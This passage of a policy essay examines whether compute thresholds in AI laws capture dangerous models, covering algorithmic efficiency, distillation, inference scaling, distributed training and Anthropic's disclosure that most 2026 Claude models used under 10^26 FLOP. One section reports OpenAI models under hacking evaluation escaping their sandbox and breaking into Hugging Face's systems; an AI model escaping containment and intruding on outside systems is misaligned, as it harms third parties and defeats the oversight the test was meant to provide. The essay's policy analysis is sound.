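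Byrnes mentions one explanation, proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman, that the brain has had too little training for its size. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that outperformed a larger model trained with the same compute, was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with a parameter for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would need 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take six million years at ten tokens per second. Animals live far too briefly for that, so their brains evolved to work with less training. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this explanation but doubts that it accounts for most of the difference.

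Training a model of that size by the Chinchilla rule would take 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, or 12,000 times the American threshold. *Moore's Law* reports a larger figure from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who estimated that a human-level system would need 10^16 FLOP per second to run but about 10^33 FLOP to train, enough to run it for three billion years.

Cotra's training figure is more than a billion times the 6 × 10^23 from the lifetime calculation, although her running figure is only ten times Carlsmith's. Nearly all of the gap comes from different assumptions about how the system learns. The lifetime calculation assumes a method that learns from as little experience as a person does, and nobody has such a method. The calculation shows that premise 3 is possible if one exists, but it doesn't show that the missing idea will be a method that learns this way.

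### What the calculation leaves out

Babies are born with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which the lifetime calculation doesn't count. Some researchers think that what a baby inherits is like the result of training over millions of earlier lifetimes. Byrnes mostly disagrees. He thinks the inherited part is largely a network layout and some settings, which a small team could get right with some trial and error.

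The size of the genome partly supports his view. It has about three billion letters, which at two bits each come to less than 800 megabytes, and they also encode the rest of the body. But a design that is short to write down can still take a long search to find, just as a thief may have to try a million combinations to open a safe with a six-digit code. If developers had to simulate a million lifetimes to find the right design, the search would take 6 × 10^29 FLOP. Premise 3 is that somebody has already found the main idea, so it excludes most of that computing. Nobody knows how much searching would remain.

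Failed runs would add to the computing needed, because developers rarely get a new method right the first time. A hundred full-length attempts would bring the total to 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the cost to between $65 million and $300 million. Developers can catch many failures early by testing on a small scale, but with an untried method they would have no scaling law for predicting the results of a large run from a small test.

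However, the failed runs would probably not bring the project under the law. California's definition counts the computing used for one model, including later modifications, and an abandoned attempt is a different model. Failures limit who can afford to develop general AI much more than they affect whether a threshold applies to it.

A child also has parents, teachers and a world to act in. Text from the internet can replace some of that. A system that had to learn by acting would need either a robot, which gathers experience only in real time, or a simulated world, which takes additional computing.

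### The first version and the cheapest one

No general AI exists, so nobody has tested any of these estimates. Developers have found that their own methods achieve much less with the same amount of computing. Google used four times the lifetime total to train PaLM, which fell far short of general AI.

Even a correct estimate of the minimum would be a poor guide to how much computing the first system uses. Byrnes's estimate allows for three years of improvements after the method is widely known. The most likely possible error he lists is that researchers miss a principle the brain uses to save computing, and make up for it with larger computers.

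Early versions of a technology are usually wasteful. Shulman notes in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* that the country with the most to spend built the first atomic bombs, while the big gains in military power per dollar came later, with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. Chess programs also became more efficient, with AlphaZero beating older ones while examining far fewer positions. If general AI follows this pattern, a company with a great many chips will probably build it first, using a training run well above the thresholds.

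Byrnes doesn't think anyone should count on that. Far more people experiment on small clusters than on the largest ones, so a start-up or a university group might find the new method. He thinks they might then work on reaching human level with the machines they had, before anyone adapted the method to a giant data centre. He also argues that even if the first version took a lot of computing to train, this would give little lasting protection, because somebody would eventually leak the trained parameters, and fine-tuning them takes far less computing than training from scratch.

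If the first general AI took a great deal of computing to train, a threshold that triggers reporting would still help a government, which would learn about the system from the developer's reports. A ceiling meant to prevent general AI altogether would work only until the computing required fell below it. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo cited an OpenAI analysis that found a 44-fold improvement in efficiency over seven years. At that pace, a training requirement of 10^27 FLOP would fall below 10^26 after about four years and below 10^25 after eight and a half. Yudkowsky accepted that if governments held all the specialised chips, the great powers could control a tamer, hypothetical kind of general AI through seven years of such progress. He was imagining a kind that nobody would be tempted to make more powerful, with settings that everyone knew to be dangerous. He didn't expect real general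 AI to be so convenient, and he also worried about how soon there would be another change of method as large as the one that began deep learning.

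## Can new methods be found without large computers?

Premise 4 is that somebody can find the missing idea without large computers. Nobody can check this for an idea that doesn't exist yet, but most of the earlier ideas in the history of language models took surprisingly little computing to find. A researcher with a small computer has a harder time telling which ideas are good than finding them, because some of the best ones show most of their advantage only in large training runs.

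### What earlier improvements took

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He worked from the developers' own reports on these models and the three earlier ones they were based on, so the list contains methods that developers used, even if other researchers rarely cite them. For each improvement, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. Where the paper described the hardware, he also worked out the combined speed of the chips.

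The transformer is on the list. Training all the models in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. A single H100, at the speed Meta achieved, could do that in 28 hours. One RTX 4090 gaming card at top speed would need less than a week.

Counting down Barnett's list gives the number of improvements whose published experiments would have fitted under various limits:

| Limit on total FLOP | Improvements under the limit (of 36) | Time on one H100 at Meta's speed |
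|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 | 3 days |
| 10^21 | 18 | 1 month |
| 10^22 | 24 | 9½ months |
| 10^23 | 29 | 8 years |
| 10^24 | 36 | 80 years |

Nine of the 36 improvements used so little compute that Barnett counts it as negligible. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to show that they worked. The improvement that used the most compute took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4% of Europe's systemic-risk threshold for a single model.

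Barnett considered limits that would cover everything a researcher ran in a given period, which is far stricter than any law in force. He found that either a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100s per researcher would have ruled out only about half the improvements. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and would accept slower AI progress for the sake of safety, so this result was inconvenient for him. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically.

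The improvements that needed the most hardware were mainly techniques for spreading a training run over many chips. One used a negligible number of operations but ran on chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s. A limit on hardware would have blocked that research, while a limit on total FLOP would not have. But someone whose new method runs on one machine doesn't need such techniques.

There are good reasons to think these figures are too low. Published papers rarely describe all the failed attempts, and Barnett didn't count later work that checked whether a method still helped in bigger models. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips may have used more compute than they needed. The amounts are also rising. Among the improvements that took a measurable amount of compute, the total grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues,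 the typical improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP. Part of the rise may be because companies have more chips to use.

A bigger problem is that the list contains only methods that ended up in large models, so it leaves out every idea that looked good in a small experiment and then failed in a large one. It shows that researchers often found good ideas with little compute, but not how often ideas that look good in small experiments also work in large ones.

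### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigates which inventions made language-model training more efficient. An earlier estimate put the gain at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a developer in 2023 could match a 2012 model's performance with 1/22,000 of the compute.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, in which a researcher removes one part of a working system to see how much it contributed. They took a small modern transformer and put back an older version of one component at a time, such as the rule for adjusting the parameters or the method for tracking word order. Then they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate reductions, including the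 one from switching from older networks to transformers, gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Even with published estimates for the inventions they couldn't test, the total factor stayed under 100.

That left a factor of more than 200 unexplained. To look for the cause, the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes and compared their scaling curves. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The curves imply a factor of about 350 when extended to the compute of notable models in 2023.

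The other gain that grew with scale came from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The total is very uncertain because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter can lower the total to 485 or raise it to 35,860. But the same two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation they tried.

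Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, got a compatible result from experiments of up to 10^19 FLOP. They combined training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes only 3.7 times. All their recipes were for transformers, so the second figure doesn't include the big change of 2017, the introduction of the transformer itself. They suspect that the main benefit of the newer recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show.

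### How a small experiment can mislead

The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues can be turned into an example. No model can predict text perfectly, so they assume that the loss never falls below 1.9. The rest of the loss depends on the training compute C:

LSTM: loss above 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

transformer: loss above 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

In their experiments the transformer was ahead from the start. But first attempts at a method are often inefficient, so suppose its inventors' first version had needed 20 times as much compute to get the same result. The table shows how far each method's loss is above 1.9, so lower is better.

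| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM | Clumsy transformer | Time on one H100 at Meta's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 3.70 | 25 seconds |
| 10^18 | 2.47 | 2.41 | 42 minutes |
| 10^20 | 1.81 | 1.57 | 3 days |
| 10^22 | 1.33 | 1.02 | 9½ months |

A researcher who stopped at 10^16 FLOP would have rejected the transformer, even though it is the better method. At 10^22 FLOP, the LSTM would need about 50 times as much compute to match even this crude transformer.

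In this case, an hour on one chip would have been enough to correct the mistake. But the crossing point rises quickly if the first version is worse. If the first version had needed 1,000 times as much compute, the curves would not have crossed until about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and would take one H100 about 40 years.

A researcher can do better by comparing how quickly each method improves as compute increases. If the new method is behind but catching up, it may be worth pursuing. Gundlach and colleagues found the difference between LSTMs and transformers this way, and their final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. So a small laboratory can find evidence that a method will do well at large scale, although forecasts from such a small range of compute are unreliable.

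Small experiments can also make a method look too good. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a finding that filtering out poor training text helps small models but harms those trained with enough compute. It also suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning may hardly work on models below a certain size. The training rewards successful answers, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. If so, someone with only small models might have tried the idea behind today's reasoning models and given up on it. The article calls the evidence for this suggestive rather than conclusive.

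If most important methods behave like the transformer, a ceiling on training compute would both stop developers from using new methods at full scale and make those methods harder to recognise. This is a point against the critics. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would hold back progress more than earlier estimates implied, and that there would be less need to restrict research as well.

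However, the critics expect a method that doesn't need a huge training run. If premise 3 is true, a fairly small experiment should be enough to show what such a method can do. The lifetime calculation in the previous section put the computing behind a human education at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. One H100 can do about 10^21 FLOP in a month, so a full test would be 600 times as large as one a determined individual could run. For a model at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the test would be 100,000 times as large. The case for premise 4 is therefore much stronger if premise 3 is true.

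### A tiny network for puzzles

The best-known recent example of research on little hardware is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau built at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal and described in *Less is More* (2025). It has 7 million parameters, about 1/58,000 as many as the largest Llama 3 model, and solves puzzles by repeatedly revising a first guess. A two-layer network starts with the puzzle, the guess and some working notes in the form of numbers. The network updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the guess, and then repeats the process.

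The model scored 44.6% on the first version of Chollet's ARC test and 7.8% on the second. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger language model, scored 37% and 4.9%. Training for ARC took about three days on four H100s, which would cost between $430 and $2,000 at October 2026 rental prices. If the chips ran at the speed Meta achieved, the training used roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP, 1/25,000 of Europe's systemic-risk threshold. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the work won first place among the papers in the 2025 ARC competition.

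It also solved 87% of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples and their shuffled copies. Training took less than 36 hours on a single graphics card. Making the network deeper reduced the score, apparently because a larger network could more easily memorise so few examples.

This result supports critics who think researchers have neglected small, clever methods. But the model can only solve the kind of puzzle it was trained on, and can't hold a conversation or write a program. The design that did best on Sudoku scored zero on mazes. Larger language models were also already ahead on ARC. Grok 4 had scored 66.7% on the first version and 16% on the second, and newer models have since done far better. Jolicoeur-Martineau doesn't know why the repeated revisions help so much, and says that choosing the right size for such networks on other problems would require scaling laws.

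The project also provides mixed evidence on whether copying the brain helps. It grew out of a slightly larger model whose designers had used neuroscience to justify its two networks. Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the biological justification, replaced the two networks with one, and got better results.

### Automated experiments on one chip

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, a program that lets an AI agent edit the training code for a small language model. The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes on one H100, keeps the change if the model predicts text better, and tries again. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. These cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

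That is impressive for two days of unsupervised work, but the work was mostly tuning. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with older search programs that adjust a fixed list of 14 settings and use no knowledge of how language models work. Each method had 24 hours on one chip. The best of the older programs reduced the prediction error from 0.991 to 0.9768. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, free to rewrite the code, reached 0.9770. The best result, 0.9739, came from combining the same model with one of the older programs.

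Agents also ran out of easy improvements. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a single agent that started from well-tuned code ran 100 experiments without finding an improvement. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values.

All these tests date from the first half of 2026, so newer models may do better. But none of the results resembles the discovery of the transformer, let alone a new theory of learning. Autoresearch also favours changes that improve results within five minutes of training, so it would tend to reject methods like those in the table above, which start badly and win later. Karpathy's plan for the leading laboratories is to let agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales.

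### Can thinking replace experiments?

Small laboratories have fewer chips, but they might make up for this by choosing their experiments better. Economists describe this kind of trade with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative prices change. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024 and this equation:

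ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If the elasticity, σ, is above 1, companies can substitute compute for researchers fairly easily, and vice versa. If it is close to zero, they need both in nearly fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use about 28% more compute per employee. They then counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford instead of its raw compute, because useful experiments may have to grow as the leading models grow. This change alone lowered the estimate to −0.10, which is effectively zero.

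These results give opposite answers, and with only 27 observations, the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio that a press report had given for OpenAI in 2024.

AI researchers disagree as well. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about what would happen if 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee. The main conclusion was that even with 900 times as much thinking, a shortage of compute for experiments would probably hold back progress. But *Resource Democratization* surveyed more than 500 AI researchers and found that they worried more about shortages of talent and data than of compute, with few differences between universities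 and companies.

AI agents that do research don't yet seem to make good use of the chips they have. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), researchers moved an agent from workstation graphics cards to eight H100s and found no consistent improvement in the papers it produced, which they blamed on its poor design of experiments. *ComputeWise* (2026) examined 148 agent runs and found that only 52% of the chip time went to work the task needed. Another 22% went to unnecessary work, and the chips sat idle for the rest. (The tasks were ones that tend to provoke waste, so the usual figure may be better.)

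More thinking between experiments may help, but the evidence is thin. In *TasteVal* (2026), researchers made Anthropic's Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results. It got about 1.38 times as much out of its experimental compute, but the total cost rose by 53%. The error range for that gain is 0.86 to 2.18 times, so there may have been no gain.

The two estimates from Whitfill and Wu may each be right for a different kind of research. Improving the largest language models requires experiments at close to their scale, and good judgement can replace only some of those experiments. The critics have in mind a researcher whose method can be shown to work in small experiments. A lack of chips is a much smaller obstacle for that researcher, and no training-compute threshold in the laws now in force for the most advanced models would apply until somebody scaled the method up.

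## Do thresholds miss powerful models?

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, said that most of the Claude models his company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less compute. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a "frontier model" under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, however capable it is.

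IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own may miss capable models. He thinks outsiders have overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses, and he attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. He still regards compute as an important basis for AI research, but he wants regulators to look also at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

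### What McCandlish did not disclose

McCandlish gave no total for any model and didn't explain how Anthropic counts compute. Different methods can give noticeably different totals, as the estimates for Llama 3 showed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. If so, the models aren't below the threshold just because Anthropic left out those stages.

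He also did not name the models. In a reply to backslashN, the forum member Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP, and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus took less. He also suggests that one of these Opus versions may have learned partly from Mythos, in which case some of the compute behind it would be counted in Mythos's total.

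If Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 is right, Anthropic surpassed that 2025 model within a year and a half using less than a fifth of the compute. Outside estimates now look less reliable, including Epoch's projection of how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure, and the company has some interest in being known for efficient training. But McCandlish also said that publishing the figure hurt Anthropic competitively, and that the lower threshold the company favours would probably affect it more than most developers.

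McCandlish's disclosure supports only part of the critics' argument. It shows that a company can build a frontier model below the American threshold, but it gives no evidence that a researcher with a gaming computer could do the same. The company is one of the richest in the field, and even a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take a thousand H100s almost two and a half years at the speed Meta achieved.

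### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

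McCandlish blames the compute threshold for this gap. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two other reasons. The duty to report covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. By that account, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even if every model involved had taken 10^27 FLOP to train. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train them.

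The incident is therefore weak evidence against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and better evidence that a law can cover the right developer without covering the event that matters.

Europe's experience supports the same conclusion. Its threshold is ten times lower, yet LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds it legally uncertain which incidents a developer must report. LawAI thinks this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report another incident, which involved the software service RubyGems in May 2026.

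California's government responded in November with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). The official announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the report's main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and expand incident reporting. It could also order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

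Taken literally, standards for "all AI companies" would apply even to companies whose models were trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. Wider incident reporting would address what happened at Hugging Face more directly, because it would change which events count as incidents.

### Better algorithms

As developers learn to do more with the same compute, more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Estimates of how fast this happens depend on what researchers measure. The table converts three results from earlier sections into yearly rates and shows how long it would take, at each rate, for developers to need only 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

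| Measurement | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's analysis: 44-fold over seven years | 1.7-fold | 4.3 years |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023: 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Major language-model developers, October 2022 to March 2025: 50-fold | 5-fold | 17 months |

Suppose a company trained a model with 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026. At the middle rate, another developer could match it with 4 × 10^25 FLOP a year later and with 10^25 by mid-2028. At the fastest rate, 10^25 would be enough by mid-2027.

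The fastest rate comes from the newest data, but it is based on the compute developers needed to reach a modest test score. It may not hold at the frontier, where some methods save more compute than in small models. The comparison between Claude and Grok 4 implies at least a fivefold saving in at most 17 months, faster than the middle rate. But the two models come from different companies, so some of the saving may come from Anthropic's own know-how.

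At these rates, a model trained with just under the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be more capable in December 2026 than when President Biden's order introduced the threshold in October 2023. Matching the 2026 model with the methods of 2023 would have taken about 17 times as much compute at the middle rate and 150 times as much at the fastest.

The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold can cover more models every year, while the models below it also become more capable. McCandlish expects algorithmic efficiency to improve even faster as AI does more of the research. If he is right, any threshold lawmakers choose will go out of date sooner than past rates of improvement suggest.

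### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a problem many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. This can greatly improve reasoning without a larger pretraining run, as it did for GPT-5.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, noticed that compute thresholds could miss powerful models when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in 2024. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he wrote that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill meant for the next generation of frontier models, probably would not have covered either model.

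The laws now in force count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but the total depends on what the developer includes. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer learns from every attempt, generating them accounts for a quarter of the total. If it discards three-quarters of them, generating accounts for more than half, and a developer that counted only the learning would report less than half of the compute it used.

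Even with a perfect count of compute, two models with the same total can also differ greatly in ability if one developer used a larger share for reinforcement learning, because the total doesn't show how each developer split the compute.

### Distillation

A developer can save much more compute through distillation, which trains a smaller model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Those answers already contain good ways of reasoning, so the student doesn't have to learn them by trial and error.

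In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B. One version, trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, solved 47% of the problems from a hard school mathematics competition, while the other, trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's larger R1 model, solved 72.6%.

Training the teacher and student together took less compute than Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The student's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, has about 32 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, one pass through them added about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the pretraining compute. The teacher's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

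A student model trained by distillation usually learns only what its teacher can already do, so a regulator who has examined the teacher should have some warning of what students will soon be able to do. That warning helps a government keep track of new abilities, but it doesn't help much in keeping certain people from getting them, because the student may be small enough for anyone to run.

Distillation is one of several ways to build on another developer's work. Ansari cites three more: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing components, and expanding an existing model instead of training a large one from scratch. In each case the new developer does only a small part of the computing.

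### Longer reasoning when a model is run

No threshold now in force counts inference compute, and some models get much better results when they use more of it. OpenAI's o3, for example, did better on Chollet's ARC puzzles with more compute per answer, although its training compute stayed the same.

Developers can also let a model try a problem many times and pick the best answer, or give it tools, a memory and a program that keeps it working towards a goal. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. A hundredfold saving may be realistic for problems where a computer can check the answer, but extra attempts help less where nobody can tell which one is right.

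Adding inference to the training total would be a hard way to close this gap. If the largest Llama 3 model reasoned for a million tokens before each answer, one answer would take about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, and it would take some 120 million answers to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The compute used for a single dangerous answer would therefore be far below the threshold, while a popular homework helper could cross it just by having many users.

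A rule could apply to large individual uses instead. Cloud companies already meter what their customers run, and Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible ways to monitor or control inference use technology that is in commercial use. But he rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable government running the model itself. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy much more than recording a company's training runs. And when people run an open-weight model on their own machines, no cloud company records their use.

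### Training spread over many sites

Ball also worried that a developer might split a training run among several data centres. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread evenly over four sites uses 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at each. SB 1047 would have made data centres identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and Ball pointed out that people can learn from such a rule exactly how to stay below the threshold.

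Training thresholds, by contrast, count all the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are, so dividing the run doesn't reduce the legal total. It only makes the total harder for outsiders to see, which helps only a dishonest company, by making it less likely to get caught.

Communication is the main technical obstacle. In ordinary training, the chips have to share their changes to the parameters after every update. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the changes to the largest Llama 3 model is 810 gigabytes, which takes almost two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Meta's run took roughly a million updates, so sending them all at that speed would take about two centuries. Newer methods reduce the traffic by letting each site make hundreds of updates before the sites combine their results, and by compressing what the sites send.

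Large companies can avoid most of this difficulty with fast private links between data centres. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its best model of 2023, across several data centres. But such companies are easy to identify, so regulators know whom to question.

Groups that pool chips over the ordinary internet have been much further behind. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using chips on three continents. This took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/8,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. Even if the largest such runs had grown tenfold a year since, they would have reached only 6 × 10^24 FLOP by late 2026. Ball himself thought it unlikely that training would ever resemble Folding@home, a project in which millions of people lent their home computers to science. So far, distributed training has created a much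 smaller gap in compute thresholds than better algorithms have.

### Sara Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker described most of these mechanisms in 2024, when she led the research arm of the AI company Cohere. She argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based on her essay, splits the argument in two. First, ability also depends on the quality of the data, the work done after pretraining and the design of the model. Second, risk depends on things other than ability, such as what data a developer used, how people use the model and how much work went into making it safe.

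The primer's best-known evidence is a list of small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute was smaller, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, or five times as much. The example still supports Hooker's argument, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

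One of the primer's objections, in July 2024, was that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so regulators might overlook present risks. This objection became outdated that same month, when Meta released the largest Llama 3 model, which was well above Europe's threshold.

Later evidence on ability is mixed. Compute was the largest single factor that Mertens and colleagues could identify, which is more than one would expect from Hooker's argument, but it explained less than half of the variation. The primer also predicted that more and more models well below a threshold would outperform models above it while facing less oversight. McCandlish's disclosure is the clearest sign yet that this has happened at the frontier.

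Her point about risk has aged best, mainly because nobody has answered it with data.

### Lower it, update it or count more

Defenders of thresholds have three obvious replies, and none of them closes every gap.

| Gap | Lower the threshold to 10^25 | Update it regularly | Count every stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Helps for a few years at most | Helps if the updates keep pace | No help |
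| Reinforcement learning | Covers more of these models | Covers more, if the number falls | Puts it in the total, but not the gain from it |
| Distillation | Misses small students | Misses small students | Helps only if the teacher's training counts |
| Longer reasoning | Covers some smaller models that reason at length | The same, if the number falls | No help, because inference is not training |
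| Many sites | No help with hidden runs | No help with hidden runs | No help unless every site keeps records |

Anthropic supports a lower threshold. It described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects this to bring more Claude models under regulation. Whether it would also burden developers of low-risk models is a separate dispute. But at the two faster rates in the earlier table, the change would offset between 17 months and two and a half years of progress, after which developers could do with 10^25 FLOP what now takes 10^26.

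A single change is therefore not enough, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the legal definition should move with the frontier. A regulator has to decide whether the threshold should follow the largest training runs or a fixed level of ability. Following the largest runs means raising the threshold as they grow, so that it still covers only the largest models. Following a fixed level of ability means lowering it as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that level, so the gap between the two thresholds is growing.

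Setting the threshold as a fraction of the largest known training run wouldn't solve this problem. A tenth of the estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and some of Anthropic's 2026 models may well be below that too. The regulator would also have to keep adjusting the threshold using only estimates of the largest run's compute.

California's lawmakers wrote in a finding in SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need new legislation. The finding doesn't mention frontier models from one of the largest companies that took too little compute to reach the threshold. McCandlish's figures give the California Department of Technology a strong reason to recommend a change in its first yearly review, due less than a month after his statement.

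The enacted laws already count every stage of training, but they still don't cover Anthropic's smaller models if McCandlish's figure includes those stages. Lawmakers could also add the compute used to train a teacher model to its student's total. A small model that learned from a few thousand answers by a 10^26 FLOP teacher would then cross the American threshold, and so might any model whose training text included some of that teacher's writing. That rule would be far too broad, and it would still have left DeepSeek's student below the European threshold.

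A trigger can miss many of these models and still cover the company that develops them. If Nesov is right that Anthropic's largest models exceed 10^26 FLOP, the company is still a frontier developer and needs a safety framework, even though most of its 2026 models don't count as frontier models. The government loses information about particular models but still knows which company to ask about them.

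The consequences are worse for an international limit that depends on finding every large computer. backslashN cites Plan A, which proposes making advances in algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster that could use them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters matter sooner, and another commenter concludes that a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that 2026 methods would cut this to about 10^26, which would still take 10,000 H100s more than nine months at the speed Meta achieved.

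## Do thresholds burden developers who pose little risk?

A threshold low enough to cover efficient models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP will also cover some weak ones. Some critics worry that thresholds will needlessly burden smaller companies, universities and developers who publish their models for anyone to use.

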